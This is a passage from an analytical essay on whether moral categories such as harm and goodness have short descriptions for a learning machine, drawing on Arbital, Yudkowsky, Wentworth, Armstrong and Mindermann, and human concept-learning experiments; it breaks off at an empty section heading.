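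Arbital argues that the message would be long because no fact rules out any particular set of values. There are endlessly many possible sets, some of them extremely complicated, and an AI couldn't deduce ours from facts that don't concern what people value. This shows that the AI needs some extra information but not how much, because some of the possible sets have short descriptions and others have long ones.

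In another example, programmers teach an AI that Alice, Bob and Carol are people, that rocks, shoes and cats are not, and that it should ask about chimpanzees and dolphins. They don't think to mention a human brain frozen in the hope of later revival. The brain is cold, motionless and silent, so by many simple measures it is more like a rock than like Alice. According to Arbital, an inductively simple category is therefore likely to exclude it, perhaps with great confidence, though someone who wants to avoid harming sapient beings should presume that it is a person.

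A simplicity prior need not exclude the brain. The description "has the brain structure of a human being" fits all the labels and includes the brain, and it is short if W covers anatomy. "Moves and talks" also fits all the labels but leaves the brain out, and a difference of a few bits in length isn't enough to decide between the two descriptions.

But Arbital and Yudkowsky both make the deeper point that labels don't reflect considerations that played no part in choosing them. Nobody used the possibility of revival to classify Alice or the rocks. Similarly, *Magical Categories* notes that someone who labelled pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece had no reason to think about life support, so the labels don't reflect what that person would have thought about it.

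If people have to argue about a frozen brain before they have any view of it, their concept may not have settled the case until the argument ended. Until then, the category would have had no definite description length either, unless there is a moral truth about the brain that they were trying to discover.

### Shapelessness and the pattern argument

McDowell's 1981 discussion of shapelessness gives a principled reason to doubt that the exceptions ever run out. On his view, an outsider who didn't share a community's moral outlook might be unable to learn how its members would apply their moral words to new cases, however many applications she had seen. The general attitude goes back to Aristotle, who warned that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* reports.

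Väyrynen quotes several later examples. Margaret Little says that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, whereas causing pain with a spinal tap need not be. She thinks only the concept of cruelty unites the cruel acts. Simon Kirchin describes an adult who doesn't share chocolate with a child. This might be cruel, but it could be kind if the child's teeth are at risk, and sharing might still be kinder if someone has just hurt the child's feelings. Kirchin suggests that such variations can continue indefinitely, so no description in non-ethical words can fully capture kindness.

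Väyrynen replies that descriptions don't seem to fully capture "horse" or "red" either. An outsider's failure to continue the series also has several possible explanations. There may be no descriptive pattern, the pattern may be too long to work out from the examples she has seen, or it may be short but require terms she lacks. Only the first explanation would support shapelessness, though a very long pattern would be enough for premise 2.

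Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that the acts called "right" must share a pattern at the descriptive level. People are finite and learn moral words from a finite number of examples, yet they apply the words to new cases and largely understand one another. If right acts had no descriptive pattern in common, it would be a mystery how anyone learned the word.

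In their example, new descriptive information changes our moral verdict twice. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and we judge it right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and we judge it wrong again.

A defender of shapelessness can answer that learners pick up an evaluative pattern. They come to see new acts as cruel, and cruelty is what the acts have in common. But the information that reaches a learner's eyes and ears is descriptive, and some process in her brain turns it into a verdict. One could in principle describe that process without moral words, which would give a descriptive rule for her verdicts. Philosophers may reply that this pattern is in the judge and not in the acts. That makes no difference to description length, because a program can decide cases by simulating the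 judge.

Finite learning also limits the length of the pattern, though this limit is less useful than it first appears. Suppose a child hears people call each of 1,000 acts cruel or not cruel and ends up with a definite boundary. Anyone with the list of acts and an exact copy of the child as she was at the start could reconstruct her boundary from the 1,000 labels. Given that list and that copy, the boundary therefore takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe. If people also explained their verdicts, that would add a finite number of bits.

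This limit takes as given everything the child started with, including whatever makes her flinch at other people's pain. Describing that might take billions of bits, and another kind of learner might lack it. The reconstruction also gives the boundary the child learned, which could be mistaken. The pattern argument is therefore a good reason to think that moral concepts have low complexity conditional on what creatures like us start with, but not that they have short descriptions in the language of physics or for a machine that starts with something different.

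The length of a normative category's description depends heavily on how considerations combine. Suppose twenty yes-or-no features of an act bear on whether it is right. If each combination of features could have either verdict, regardless of the others, the rule would need a table of 2^20 entries, or about a million bits. If each feature always counts by a fixed amount for or against the act, the rule needs only twenty weights and a threshold, which take 168 bits at eight bits each.

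Kirchin's chocolate case suggests that features don't behave so simply, because giving a child what she wants may count for an act in one situation and against it in another. Allowing each of the 190 pairs of features its own eight-bit adjustment adds 1,520 bits, for a total of 1,688, which is still tiny compared with the full table. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can accept that a feature sometimes counts the other way, since a rule may specify when it does. The description reaches its worst-case length only if features interact in too many ways for a modest set of adjustments to capture, and a few examples can't show that they do.

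Jackson, Pettit and Smith have a second argument, which Tsu examines in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013). It starts from the platitude that words apply to things because of how those things are. They infer that the acts a moral word applies to must share something in their nature. But the platitude is true even if each act is right because of its own features and no two right acts share any of them. Tsu concludes that there is no compelling argument against the shapelessness thesis and some good reason to believe it. The argument from learning is harder to dismiss, because it starts from the fact that people do learn to apply moral words.

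### Short moral theories

Some moral philosophers think they have already found the pattern. On one form of utilitarianism, an act is right if no available alternative would produce more total welfare. Once the learner has a definition of welfare, this rule is very short. Applying it could take an enormous amount of calculation, because the consequences of an act go on for a long time, but definition length doesn't include running time. Like the first definition of poison, the rule classifies things by their effects.

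Someone can accept such a rule without thinking that goodness is nothing but welfare. Väyrynen points out that a non-naturalist, who takes goodness to be a different sort of property from anything science describes, can still hold that all and only intrinsically good things increase utility.

Defining welfare could make the description long again. A hedonist defines it as pleasure minus pain, which is short if W contains those concepts. A critic will object that this definition counts someone whose pleasure comes from electrodes as doing very well. The hedonist can reply that the person is doing very well and that our reluctance to say so is a mistake. Someone who says instead that only worthwhile pleasures count has to define "worthwhile", and that definition could also be long.

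Hedonism has a short description partly because it contradicts many of the judgements that made morality look complicated. If hedonism is true, a learner that adopts it will classify acts as right or wrong correctly, but many of its classifications will look wrong to the people who supplied its labels, because most people don't apply moral words as hedonists do. The length of the description of "right" depends on whether the target is the true boundary or the one people follow when they use the word. Yudkowsky is mostly concerned with the second, since he wants a machine to do what people would endorse after reflection.

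Theories with several principles are longer but need not be hopelessly long. W. D. Ross listed about seven basic duties, including keeping promises, showing gratitude and not injuring others. If each takes 50 bits given W, the list takes 350 bits. Ross left the weighing of conflicting duties to judgement, so his theory doesn't classify every case. A description of how to weigh them might be short or very long.

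### Moral properties as reference magnets

Some moral realists would reject the comparison between kinds and norms because they think moral properties are among the most natural there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that non-naturalist realists may count goodness, betterness or moral permissibility as perfectly natural in Lewis's sense. Lewis ranks properties by length of definition, so each of these would then take a single word, while "tiger" would need a long definition.

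The main argument for this view comes from the philosophy of language. Imagine two planets whose inhabitants both use the word "wrong" to criticise acts and to decide what to avoid. On one planet, their use of the word depends on the consequences of acts, and on the other it depends on a list of duties. If a traveller from one planet says a lie was wrong and her host on the other denies it, they seem to disagree. But if a word stands for whatever property guides its use, they are talking about different properties and both may be right. Colour words do seem to work this way. If two communities draw the line between red and orange in slightly different places, we would say they mean slightly different things by "red".

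Mark van Roojen in 2006, and Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson in 2016, explained the difference with Lewis's idea, known as *reference magnetism*, that words attach more readily to more natural properties, even if people's use of the words fits those properties imperfectly. If wrongness is much more natural than any nearby alternative, the word "wrong" refers to it on both planets, so the traveller and her host disagree about the same thing. No shade of red is much more natural than the shades near it. Edwards argues in *The Eligibility of Ethical Naturalism* that a similar supplement could help modified versions of the view that moral properties are ordinary natural ones.

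Naturalness is not the only proposed explanation for the stability of "wrong". Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, instead derives it from a theory of how to interpret thinkers, combined with moral assumptions. There may also be more than one reference magnet. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) quotes Timothy Williamson's remark that the properties two groups pick out need not be equally natural, only natural enough for each group's attitudes to pick them out. The groups could then mean different things, though they might still disagree about whose distinction was more natural.

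Even if wrongness is a reference magnet, that would give little help to a learner. The theory explains how a community can refer to wrongness while applying the word to many acts that aren't wrong. A learner could likewise have a word that refers to wrongness and still apply it to the wrong acts. To refute premise 2 in the sense that matters for premise 3, the realist would have to show that wrongness has a short description in the code the learner uses. Showing that wrongness is basic in the structure of reality doesn't establish this.

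Under the revised premise 1, the realist also needs moral properties to save bits in describing some body of data. That is difficult for anyone who thinks goodness has no effects on what we observe. Beliefs about goodness affect what people do, but a learner could use those beliefs to predict behaviour whether or not they were true.

### Long rules and arbitrary rules

Yudkowsky and Arbital tend to treat the length and the arbitrariness of a category's rule as one property. A rule is *long* if it takes many bits to state. It is *arbitrary* here if no amount of evidence about the things being classified would tell a learner to adopt it over other rules. Somebody's choice or valuation then has to settle which rule to use, though there may be good reasons for the choice.

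| | Facts about the cases settle the boundary | Someone's choice or values settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Short rule | Gold | Adulthood begins at 18 |
| Long rule | Tigers | A national tax code |

The poison cases are evidence that some moral boundaries belong in the right-hand column, but they provide little evidence about the row. Dupré would also object that biologists' interests help to settle the boundary of "tiger", so the columns differ only in degree.

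A simplicity prior penalises long rules, whether or not they are arbitrary, but a learner can still get a short arbitrary rule wrong. Picking one age from 0 to 127 takes seven bits, so seven well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find the age at which adulthood begins. If the labelled examples are all five-year-olds and forty-year-olds, however, every starting age from 6 to 40 fits them. A learner that preferred round numbers in binary might settle on 16 or 32, and more examples of the same two ages wouldn't correct it. Measuring everyone's height, strength and vocabulary wouldn't help either, because these change gradually and don't single out a birthday.

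The learner of "gold" has an advantage over the learner of "adulthood" because it can keep examining metals after the labels run out. It can find the gap between 78 and 79 protons, which coincides with differences in density and melting point. For adulthood, the relevant evidence is in statutes and in what people say about the age of majority. A defender of the argument could therefore give up the claim that normative categories take long descriptions and still expect learners to draw the categories' boundaries in the wrong place when labels are scarce and nothing else they observe reveals what people have chosen or care about.

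## Describing normative categories through a model of people

Most learners of moral words observe much more than labelled acts. A child overhears years of quarrels, apologies and gossip, and a machine trained on novels and newspapers reads more of them than any child could hear. To predict what people will do or say next, such a learner needs some model of what they care about. The strongest reply to premise 2 is that this model already contains most of what is needed to define harm or fairness. Even if the full definitions are enormously long, the length that matters is K(c|W), the length for a learner that already has a model W of the world.

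### Compressing the classifiers along with the data

Yudkowsky's example of the smile shows how the reply works. People find "expression of a happy person" a short description because "happy" and "person" are basic concepts for them. A program that starts from pixels has neither, so "whatever sets off a smile detector" may be shorter in its language. The remedy is to make the program describe a great deal of human life at the same time:

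1. Gather a large record D of photographs, texts and historical documents from many societies.
2. List many categories, perhaps one for each common noun, and label the items in D that fall under each.
3. Find classifiers c1, …, cn that fit the labels and minimise K(D + c1 + … + cn), where the plus sign means writing one thing after another.
4. For a new category, choose the classifier that fits the new labels and adds least to this total.

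The amount that a classifier x adds to a collection y is

K(x|y) = K(x + y) − K(y)

This difference equals the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y, to within an error that grows with the logarithm of the lengths involved. For ten trillion bits, that logarithm is about 43, more than the 20 bits that separated "harms someone" from "causes tissue damage". The formula is therefore better suited to showing that a million-bit definition becomes short than to ranking two short definitions.

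Suppose that a recogniser for people takes a million bits to write from scratch. People appear in nearly every photograph and document in D, and knowing that a shape is a person helps to predict two eyes, a nose and clothes. The recogniser might save billions of bits, so the shortest description of D will contain it anyway. A classifier for smiles can then refer to it. If W has about 130,000 entries, each reference takes 17 bits. "Expression of a happy person" takes three references plus perhaps ten bits to join them, or about 61 bits in total. A classifier that had to include its own recogniser for people would take more than a million.

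The same goes for values, if the learner needs them to explain the record. For example, a man in a video smiles because he is eating chocolate and likes it, and a letter makes sense once the reader knows that its recipient broke a promise. If entries for wanting, promising and injuring help to compress D, a classifier for harm can use them too. Human values can then be as complex as Yudkowsky thinks without being complex relative to the data. Arbital claims that stating which side effects matter takes a long message even in a rich factual language, but this would hold only if the language left out the facts about what people object to.

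But compressing everything together also shortens the descriptions of the proxies. People draw smileys, so W will have an entry for them, and "smile-shaped thing" might take 40 bits. That is 21 bits fewer than the intended category, so a simplicity prior favours the proxy by about two million to one. If the labels contain only human smiles and things that look nothing like smiles, the learner will still choose the proxy. The intended category is now among the shorter candidates, though, so a few well-chosen labels, such as a smiley marked "not a smile", could be enough to pick it out.

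A classifier for good acts also needs a description of each act as input. If the description leaves out a bystander affected by the act, even a perfect classifier can give the wrong verdict.

### Whether the model has an entry for values

A model can predict people perfectly without making their values easy to find. A simulation of every molecule in a city would predict each quarrel and apology, and it would contain the inhabitants' values somewhere, just as the inhabitants do. But a program that extracts those values from the positions of molecules might be as long as a definition written from scratch. Similarly, a molecular simulation of a forest would contain trees without labelling them as trees.

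Wentworth made this comparison in 2020. He argued that real learners, unlike the simulation, can't keep track of every molecule. They need summaries of whatever matters at a distance, and "tree" is such a summary. Some networks trained on images do have a simple internal signal for trees. Wentworth estimated a chance of about 70% that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would contain a similarly simple representation of human values. He gave only a 10–20% chance that a system with such a representation would end up using it after further training on labels, so the chance of both was roughly 10%.

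He later narrowed the claim to the *inputs* to human values, meaning the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. He expected these to be natural abstractions, but was much less sure about the values themselves, because cultures differ more over values than over what counts as a tree. This weakens the reply to premise 2, because a learner with entries for everything people care about, but none for how they weigh those things, must learn the weights from labels. That adds 168 bits if twenty weights and a threshold are enough, as in the previous section's example, and more if the considerations interact.

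Some of the dispute comes from an ambiguity in "natural". A concept can be natural because people anywhere would probably arrive at it, as geometers would with the sphere, or because anyone who studied human beings would soon form it, as they would with the outline of a human body. Values might be natural in either sense, and the reply needs only the second. The reply gives no reason to expect that a learner whose data are all about stars, or all about medieval villages, would have a concept of what people value now.

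*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* makes a related distinction between concepts like "dog" and concepts like "pawn". A system that reliably recognises dogs may have no better way to do it than by the features people use, so its concept is unlikely to become stranger as the system improves. The concept of a pawn stands for rules that people adopted for a game, and nobody would invent it without having that game in mind, so different learners are under less pressure to converge on it. Moral categories resemble pawns in part, since people use them to regulate how they treat one another. But a learner that has to predict chess games will soon need a concept of pawns.

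The essay also suggests that more capable systems may replace our theoretical concepts, as physicists have replaced those of the ancient Greeks. A model that predicted people through some future neuroscience might then have no concept of "wanting". This is less of a worry for a learner whose record is mostly text. It has to predict sentences that contain the word "wants", which requires something close to the ordinary concept, however crude that concept is as neuroscience.

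There is also disagreement about how closely learners' concepts would match. Wentworth expects the available abstractions to be roughly discrete, so that a learner either has the concept of a tree or lacks it, and no other concept is arbitrarily close to it. One objection is that when a photograph of a dog is reduced to 100 colours, the best palette changes slightly with the measure of error, and again if the dog turns its head. Wentworth answers that such differences stay small. A clustering program might divide some points into two clusters or six, but it won't produce a continuous range of groupings in between.

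Small differences still matter in borderline cases, where one learner might count a petrified trunk or a plastic Christmas tree as a tree and another might not. According to the argument, borderline cases are also where problems with values are likely to arise.

### Several short pointers to value

A *pointer* is a message that selects a category from W. "What people call good", "what the raters reward", "what people would endorse on reflection" and "what is good" are pointers that someone might have in mind when labelling acts. Most examples get the same label under all four pointers. For instance, scalding a child is labelled bad under each of them.

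Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that it matters a great deal whether an AI system follows instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. Suppose a smoker sends someone out for cigarettes. His instruction is to buy cigarettes, and his intention is to get his usual brand. His purchases reveal a preference for twenty a day, but he might prefer to quit if he were better informed. Quitting would also serve his interests. Whether it is right to overrule him is a question about values, and none of the other five is enough to settle it.

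With references at 17 bits each, the lengths of the four pointers might look like this:

| Pointer | Bits given W | A case that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| What people call good | 30 | Neighbours in 1750 praise a slave trader as a good man |
| What the raters reward | 60 | A rater approves a confident answer because she has no time to check it |
| What people would endorse on reflection | 100 | A frozen brain that nobody has yet thought about |
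| What is good | Unknown | Any case in which everyone is mistaken |

The numbers are invented, but there are reasons for the order. A model trained on text mostly predicts what people say, so the first pointer needs little more than a reference to the word "good". The pointer to raters must also specify which people and which task. If D predates the rating, W has no entry for the raters, and the pointer must describe them. The pointer to reflection needs several settings, such as who reflects, for how long, with what information, and what happens if they still disagree. At eight bits each, five settings add 40 bits.

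On this estimate, a simplicity prior favours common usage over reflective endorsement by 2^70 to 1. The labels might change that, though not necessarily in the direction the people collecting them want. Suppose the raters depart from common usage in one case out of a hundred, in a way that W can predict. A learner that points to common usage has to treat those departures as noise, which adds about 0.08 bits per label to its total description length. A learner that points to the raters predicts the labels exactly. Its pointer is 30 bits longer, so its total description becomes the shorter one after about 370 labels.

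In this example, more labels of the same kind make the result worse for anyone who wanted common usage. Wentworth's 2020 argument faces the same problem. The labels have to be good enough for the learner to identify human values, yet bad enough that it can't work out how people produced them. He admitted that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions.

Common usage also varies between groups. A good predictor of people will separately model what Catholics, libertarians and nurses say about values. Choosing among a thousand groups takes only ten bits, and one group's usage may well fit the labels better than the category the designer intended.

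The learner can't judge cases using the phrase "what is good" alone, though it looks as short as any of these. The learner also needs a theory of goodness, and the record contains only people's theories. If hedonism is true, a 17-bit reference to pleasure would be enough, but the record may contain nothing that shows the learner this is the right reference.

Moral realism doesn't remove the difficulty. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* quotes Richard Boyd's remark that the subject matter of each community's moral inquiry would be independent of its theories and beliefs. But which subject matter a community's words pick out still depends on the people in it. A pointer that relies on the word "good" may therefore need extra bits to specify whose use of the word is meant.

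*Human Values ≠ Goodness*, a 2025 essay, argues against defining human values as goodness or the reverse, because the two terms differ in how people use them, where the concepts come from and what mental pictures they evoke. If so, a learner could represent human values very well and have no representation of goodness. There are also moral doubts about equating the two. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad question whether human preferences are the right target for AI systems, given that some people are sociopaths and sadists.

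*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* proposes to measure a concept's naturalness by how easy it is to point to in efficient representations of our universe. It predicts that AI systems will use the most natural abstraction in a cluster of related ones, and asks which abstraction is most natural in the cluster around the values we would be happy, if fully informed, for powerful systems to pursue. On the estimates above, the most natural would be what people call good. "Happy if fully informed" is closer to the reflective pointer, which is 70 bits longer.

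### One policy and several sets of wants

The reply assumes that a learner needs to know what people want in order to predict them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a reason to doubt this. They consider a learner that has observed someone so thoroughly that it knows her *policy* π, which specifies what she does in every situation. The learner then tries to explain the policy by a hidden *reward function* R, which gives how much she wants each action in each situation, and a hidden *planner* p, which turns those wants into actions and includes her foresight, forgetfulness and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the policy if p(R) = π.

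Suppose that a commuter takes her umbrella whenever it rains, except on Mondays, when she leaves it at home and gets wet. The ordinary explanation is that she wants to stay dry and is forgetful on Mondays. Other pairs fit equally well, but they would lead an assistant who served her supposed wants to do very different things:

| Her planner | What she wants | On a wet Monday | On a wet Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
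| Sensible, but forgetful on Mondays | To stay dry | Hand her the umbrella | Hand her the umbrella |
| Perfectly rational | To do exactly what she does | Leave it at home | Hand her the umbrella |
| Perfectly anti-rational | To avoid doing what she does | Hand her the umbrella | Hide it |
| Ignores her wants | Nothing | Anything | Anything |
| Self-defeating, except on Mondays | To get wet | Hide it | Hide it |

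Watching her for longer doesn't help, because all five pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation. Any reward function fits some planner, since a planner can ignore the reward and output π. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards to conclude that, whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function it can't rule out.

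A simplicity prior, the usual remedy for this kind of problem, fails here. To see why, let N be the length of the shortest program for π.

No pair that fits can be much shorter than N bits, because applying the planner to the reward gives π, and the instruction to apply it takes only a few bits.

The planner that ignores an empty reward comes close to this minimum. Its program consists of π, an instruction to disregard the input, and a reward function that is always zero.

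The rational pair is about as short. Define the reward as

R_π(s, a) = 1 if π(s) = a, and 0 otherwise

and let the planner choose the action with the highest reward. It will always choose what the commuter actually does. This takes π, a comparison and a short loop.

To get the anti-rational pair, put a minus sign in front of the reward and have the planner choose the action with the lowest score. The same trick works on any pair. Define −p as the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

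(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Adding two minus signs therefore turns the description "wants to stay dry, forgetful on Mondays" into "wants to get wet, self-defeating except on Mondays", and adding two more turns it back.

If each of these conversions adds at most c bits, the three degenerate pairs are all within c bits of the shortest pair, and every pair is within c bits of its negative. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *reasonable* if c is small. They acknowledge that a language could be designed to make the sensible pair far shorter than the others. Penalising running time as well as length doesn't help, because a planner that ignores its reward takes about as long to run as the policy.

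These results still allow the pairs to differ greatly in probability, because under a simplicity prior even a ten-bit difference gives odds of about a thousand to one. The theorems limit the size of the difference but don't give its direction, which can depend on the choice of language rather than on anything about the commuter. For example, wanting to stay dry might come out shorter in a language with a built-in instruction to pick the highest score, and longer in one built around picking the lowest.

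Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, partly because human irrationality is full of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to get the size of every such effect right.

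They add that judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A division of someone's behaviour into wants and mistakes therefore contains information about whoever made it as well as the person it describes. Thousands of years of work on human rationality have also produced no simple method for inferring wants from behaviour.

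### Replies to the theorem

The conjecture is more vulnerable than the theorems. The sensible pair is complicated, but the policy is too, so the pair isn't necessarily longer. If wants and plans produce the commuter's behaviour, the sensible pair might be the shortest way to generate π, and the theorems don't exclude this. In that case, the program that ignores her wants would be slightly longer, because it would contain the sensible pair in order to compute π.

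A defender of the conjecture can answer that the sensible pair also measures how badly the commuter serves her own wants in each situation, which the policy doesn't. Because the pair gives this extra information, it should take a longer program to describe than the policy alone. But this assumes that the extra information isn't already implicit in the shortest program for the policy, which is what the two sides disagree about.

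The more serious doubt is that people may not have a reward function at all. If habits, drives and social pressures produce behaviour together, the shortest program for π might have a dozen parts, none of which is a reward function. Somebody would still have to decide which parts to respect as wants and which to correct as mistakes.

Critics also object that the argument proves too much, because it seems to apply equally to physics. Physical laws turn initial conditions into the whole history of the universe, E. One could instead assume no initial conditions and adopt the law "E happens", or treat E as the initial condition and adopt a law that changes nothing. Either combination would be nearly as short as the shortest description of E, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

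*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why the two cases differ. If a rival to general relativity makes exactly the same predictions, a physicist can use either theory, and it doesn't matter which is more probable. Two sets of preferences can also make exactly the same predictions, but an assistant might hand over the umbrella when acting on one set and hide it when acting on the other.

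This answer works for prediction, but people also use physical laws to work out what would have happened in other circumstances, and a degenerate law would be useless for that. Still, a physicist can often create those circumstances and observe the result. Putting the commuter in a new situation doesn't help distinguish between the pairs in the table, because it only reveals more of her policy, which every pair already fits.

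She could tell us that she forgot, but her speech is also behaviour, so all five pairs predict the same words. To treat those words as evidence about what she wants, we have to assume that people usually know what they want and say so. That assumption may be quite short, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple *normative assumptions* of this kind will be enough. They insist only that nobody can derive the assumptions from observed behaviour alone.

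In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be trying to seduce him by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the tens. Looking inside her head might provide some evidence about which explanation is right.

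These two wants are opposites, but the same action fits both. The calculations behind it differ, because one estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are good, while the other estimates them from Bob's manner and calls if they are bad. Someone who could read her algorithm and knew what its variables stood for could tell which calculation she was using. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a complete model of the human brain would help, and guessed that he would say no, unless one also had a function that turned a snapshot of the brain into beliefs, preferences and biases. The simulated city raised the same problem.

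*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* applies this to the reason for attributing wants at all. Daniel Dennett recommends treating people as having beliefs and desires because this helps predict them. Someone who wants to satisfy people's preferences has a different aim, and the attributions that predict best need not be the right ones to act on. Compressing data serves only the aim of prediction, so the reply to premise 2 can't assume that whatever W uses to predict people is what they value.

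But people largely agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. People also write down these judgements, so a large record of human life includes many remarks that somebody forgot her umbrella and hardly any that she secretly enjoys getting wet. A learner doesn't need to divide anyone's behaviour into a planner and a reward to predict that the commuter's colleagues will say she forgot her umbrella, because that remark is part of the colleagues' policy.

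"What people would say she wants" therefore remains a short pointer. The theorem applies to "what she wants" but not to this pointer, and the two refer to different things whenever her colleagues are wrong about her.

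## Simplicity in human concept learning

According to premise 3, a simplicity prior governs learning systems. Psychologists have tested versions of this claim on people for decades. They have mostly used artificial concepts, such as invented species of amoeba, because an experimenter can calculate the description length of these concepts but not of "unfair".

### How hard a rule is to learn

In 1961 Roger Shepard and two colleagues studied concepts that divide eight objects, each described by three yes-or-no features, into four members and four non-members. Every such concept has one of six logical forms, and people find some much harder to learn than others. Feldman explained the order of difficulty in his 2000 paper *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*. He measured each concept by its *Boolean complexity*, the number of feature terms in the shortest formula that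 defines it using "and", "or" and "not". "Large and dark, or large and light" has four terms but reduces to "large", so its complexity is 1. "Large and dark, or small and light" can't be shortened, so its complexity is 4. The six forms have complexities of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches their order of difficulty, with the middle three about equally hard.

Feldman then tested 41 logical forms on 215 people. A screen showed drawings of amoebas that differed in the number, size, shape and shading of their nuclei, with all the members of a "species" at the top and all the non-members below. After 10 to 20 seconds the drawings disappeared, and participants had to say whether each amoeba belonged to the species. Accuracy fell as complexity rose. People also did better when the smaller set was called the species. Together, these two factors explained half of the variance in accuracy. The second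 may also explain the old finding that people learn "large and dark" more easily than "large or dark", although each has two terms, because only a quarter of the objects are large and dark while three quarters are large or dark.

Fass and Feldman extended the test to features that vary continuously. Fourteen people played a video game in which they had to destroy enemy spaceships and land friendly ones, telling them apart by the height of a tube and the radius of a pod. On a four-by-four grid of possible ships, four squares held enemies or friends according to a rule that changed from game to game. Fass and Feldman described each rule in a code whose symbols stand for rectangles on the grid, and the descriptions were 8 to 28 bits long. Description length explained 38% of the variance in performance over 168 games. Fass and Feldman note that a different code would have given different lengths.

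In *The logic of human learning*, a commentary on the amoeba experiments, Chater (2000) suggested that Boolean complexity measures the "naturalness" of a concept. It doesn't under the revised premise 1. Each possible amoeba appeared exactly once, so no grouping could shorten a list of them, and every species had a compression gain of zero. The easiest species resembled "has feature eleven" in the warehouse. The results are good evidence that people find long definitions hard, but no evidence that they favour concepts that save bits.

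They also don't test how people choose among many boundaries that all fit the examples, and the argument about norms depends on that step. Feldman's participants saw where every amoeba belonged, so only one boundary fit, and the difficulty was in understanding and remembering it. Someone learning "harm" from six examples has to make that choice.

### Which boundary people choose

In *Simplicity and informativeness in semantic category systems* (Carr, Smith and colleagues, 2020), participants learned four nonsense names, such as "zix", for 64 circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line drawn inside. Each participant saw the names of 32 circles and then had to name all 64. The first person in each of the 12 chains learned names that a computer had assigned at random, and each later person trained on half of the previous person's answers. In *iterated learning* of this kind, learners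 fill gaps in the data with their own expectations, which become more visible with every generation.

The researchers compared two priors. The first, a simplicity prior, measures description length in Fass and Feldman's rectangle code and favours a few broad stripes. The second favours names that would help a listener guess which circle a speaker has in mind. Its stronger form favours using all four names, each for a compact quarter of the grid.

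Only one chain kept four names. Eight ended with three, one with two, and two with a single name for every circle. Every chain that kept more than one name divided the circles into stripes by one feature. After the researchers excluded a quarter of the participants, whose answers bore little relation to their training, the simplicity prior fit the answers 2^5960 times better than the one rival it was compared with. That factor is so large partly because there were over 10,000 answers, and it comes to a little more than half a bit per answer.

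The best-fitting version of the prior was slightly steeper than the standard one, with each extra bit dividing a hypothesis's probability by about 2.6 instead of 2. This is the closest thing to direct support in people for premise 3. But the result covers only circles and assumes a code that the researchers chose. That code treats size and angle alike, yet eight chains divided the circles by angle and only two by size. Carr and colleagues suggest that angle may be more striking or easier to judge. Either way, people's own code seems to give angle a shorter description.

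Speakers may restore distinctions that learners drop. Carr and colleagues attribute the finer distinctions in real languages to the needs of communication. Cantonese, for example, has a different word for each of the four grandparents. People who argue about whether a killing was murder or self-defence presumably have a similar reason to keep that distinction, which a learner on her own would blur.

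### Sorting without labels

The revised premise 1 concerns compression gain, so a better test is to let people group things as they please. In *Measuring category intuitiveness in unconstrained categorization tasks*, Pothos, Perlman and colleagues (2011) gave 169 students nine sets of 16 spider-like drawings that differed in body and leg length. The students could make as many groups as they wanted. Sixteen drawings can be sorted in 10.4 billion ways, so dozens of people would be unlikely to produce the same sorting by chance.

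One of the theories they tested is a version of MDL. It treats a grouping as a claim that any two drawings in the same group are more alike than any two in different groups. The more of these comparisons are correct, the fewer bits remain to be stated. The last column below gives the description length with groups as a percentage of the length without them, so lower figures mean more compression.

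| Set of drawings | People who produced the most common sorting | Description length with groups |
|---|---|---|
| Five tight clusters | 60 | 74.9% |
| Three clusters | 55 | 58.9% |
| Two clusters | 32 | 50.2% |
| Two spread-out clusters | 8 | 50.2% |
| Random scatter | 3 | 73.1% |

On this measure the five tight clusters compress about as badly as random scatter, yet more people agreed about them than about any other set. Over all nine sets, the correlation between compression and agreement was only 0.21, too small to distinguish from chance. A plain ratio of distances within groups to distances between groups tracked agreement far more closely, with a correlation of 0.83. In a regression, the tightness of the clusters mattered much more than the distance between them or their number, although a regression with four predictors and nine data points can't establish much.

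This counts against one code, which records only which pairs are more alike. Once two clusters are far enough apart, all its comparisons are true, however loose the clusters are. A code that recorded the measurements would be shorter for tighter clusters, because halving a cluster's width in both directions saves about two bits per drawing, or 32 bits for a set of 16. On other data, *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) reports that another information-theoretic account explains human categorisation at least as well as four established models. So people may well group things in ways that save bits, but nobody has yet identified the code.

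### Equally long rules that are not equally easy

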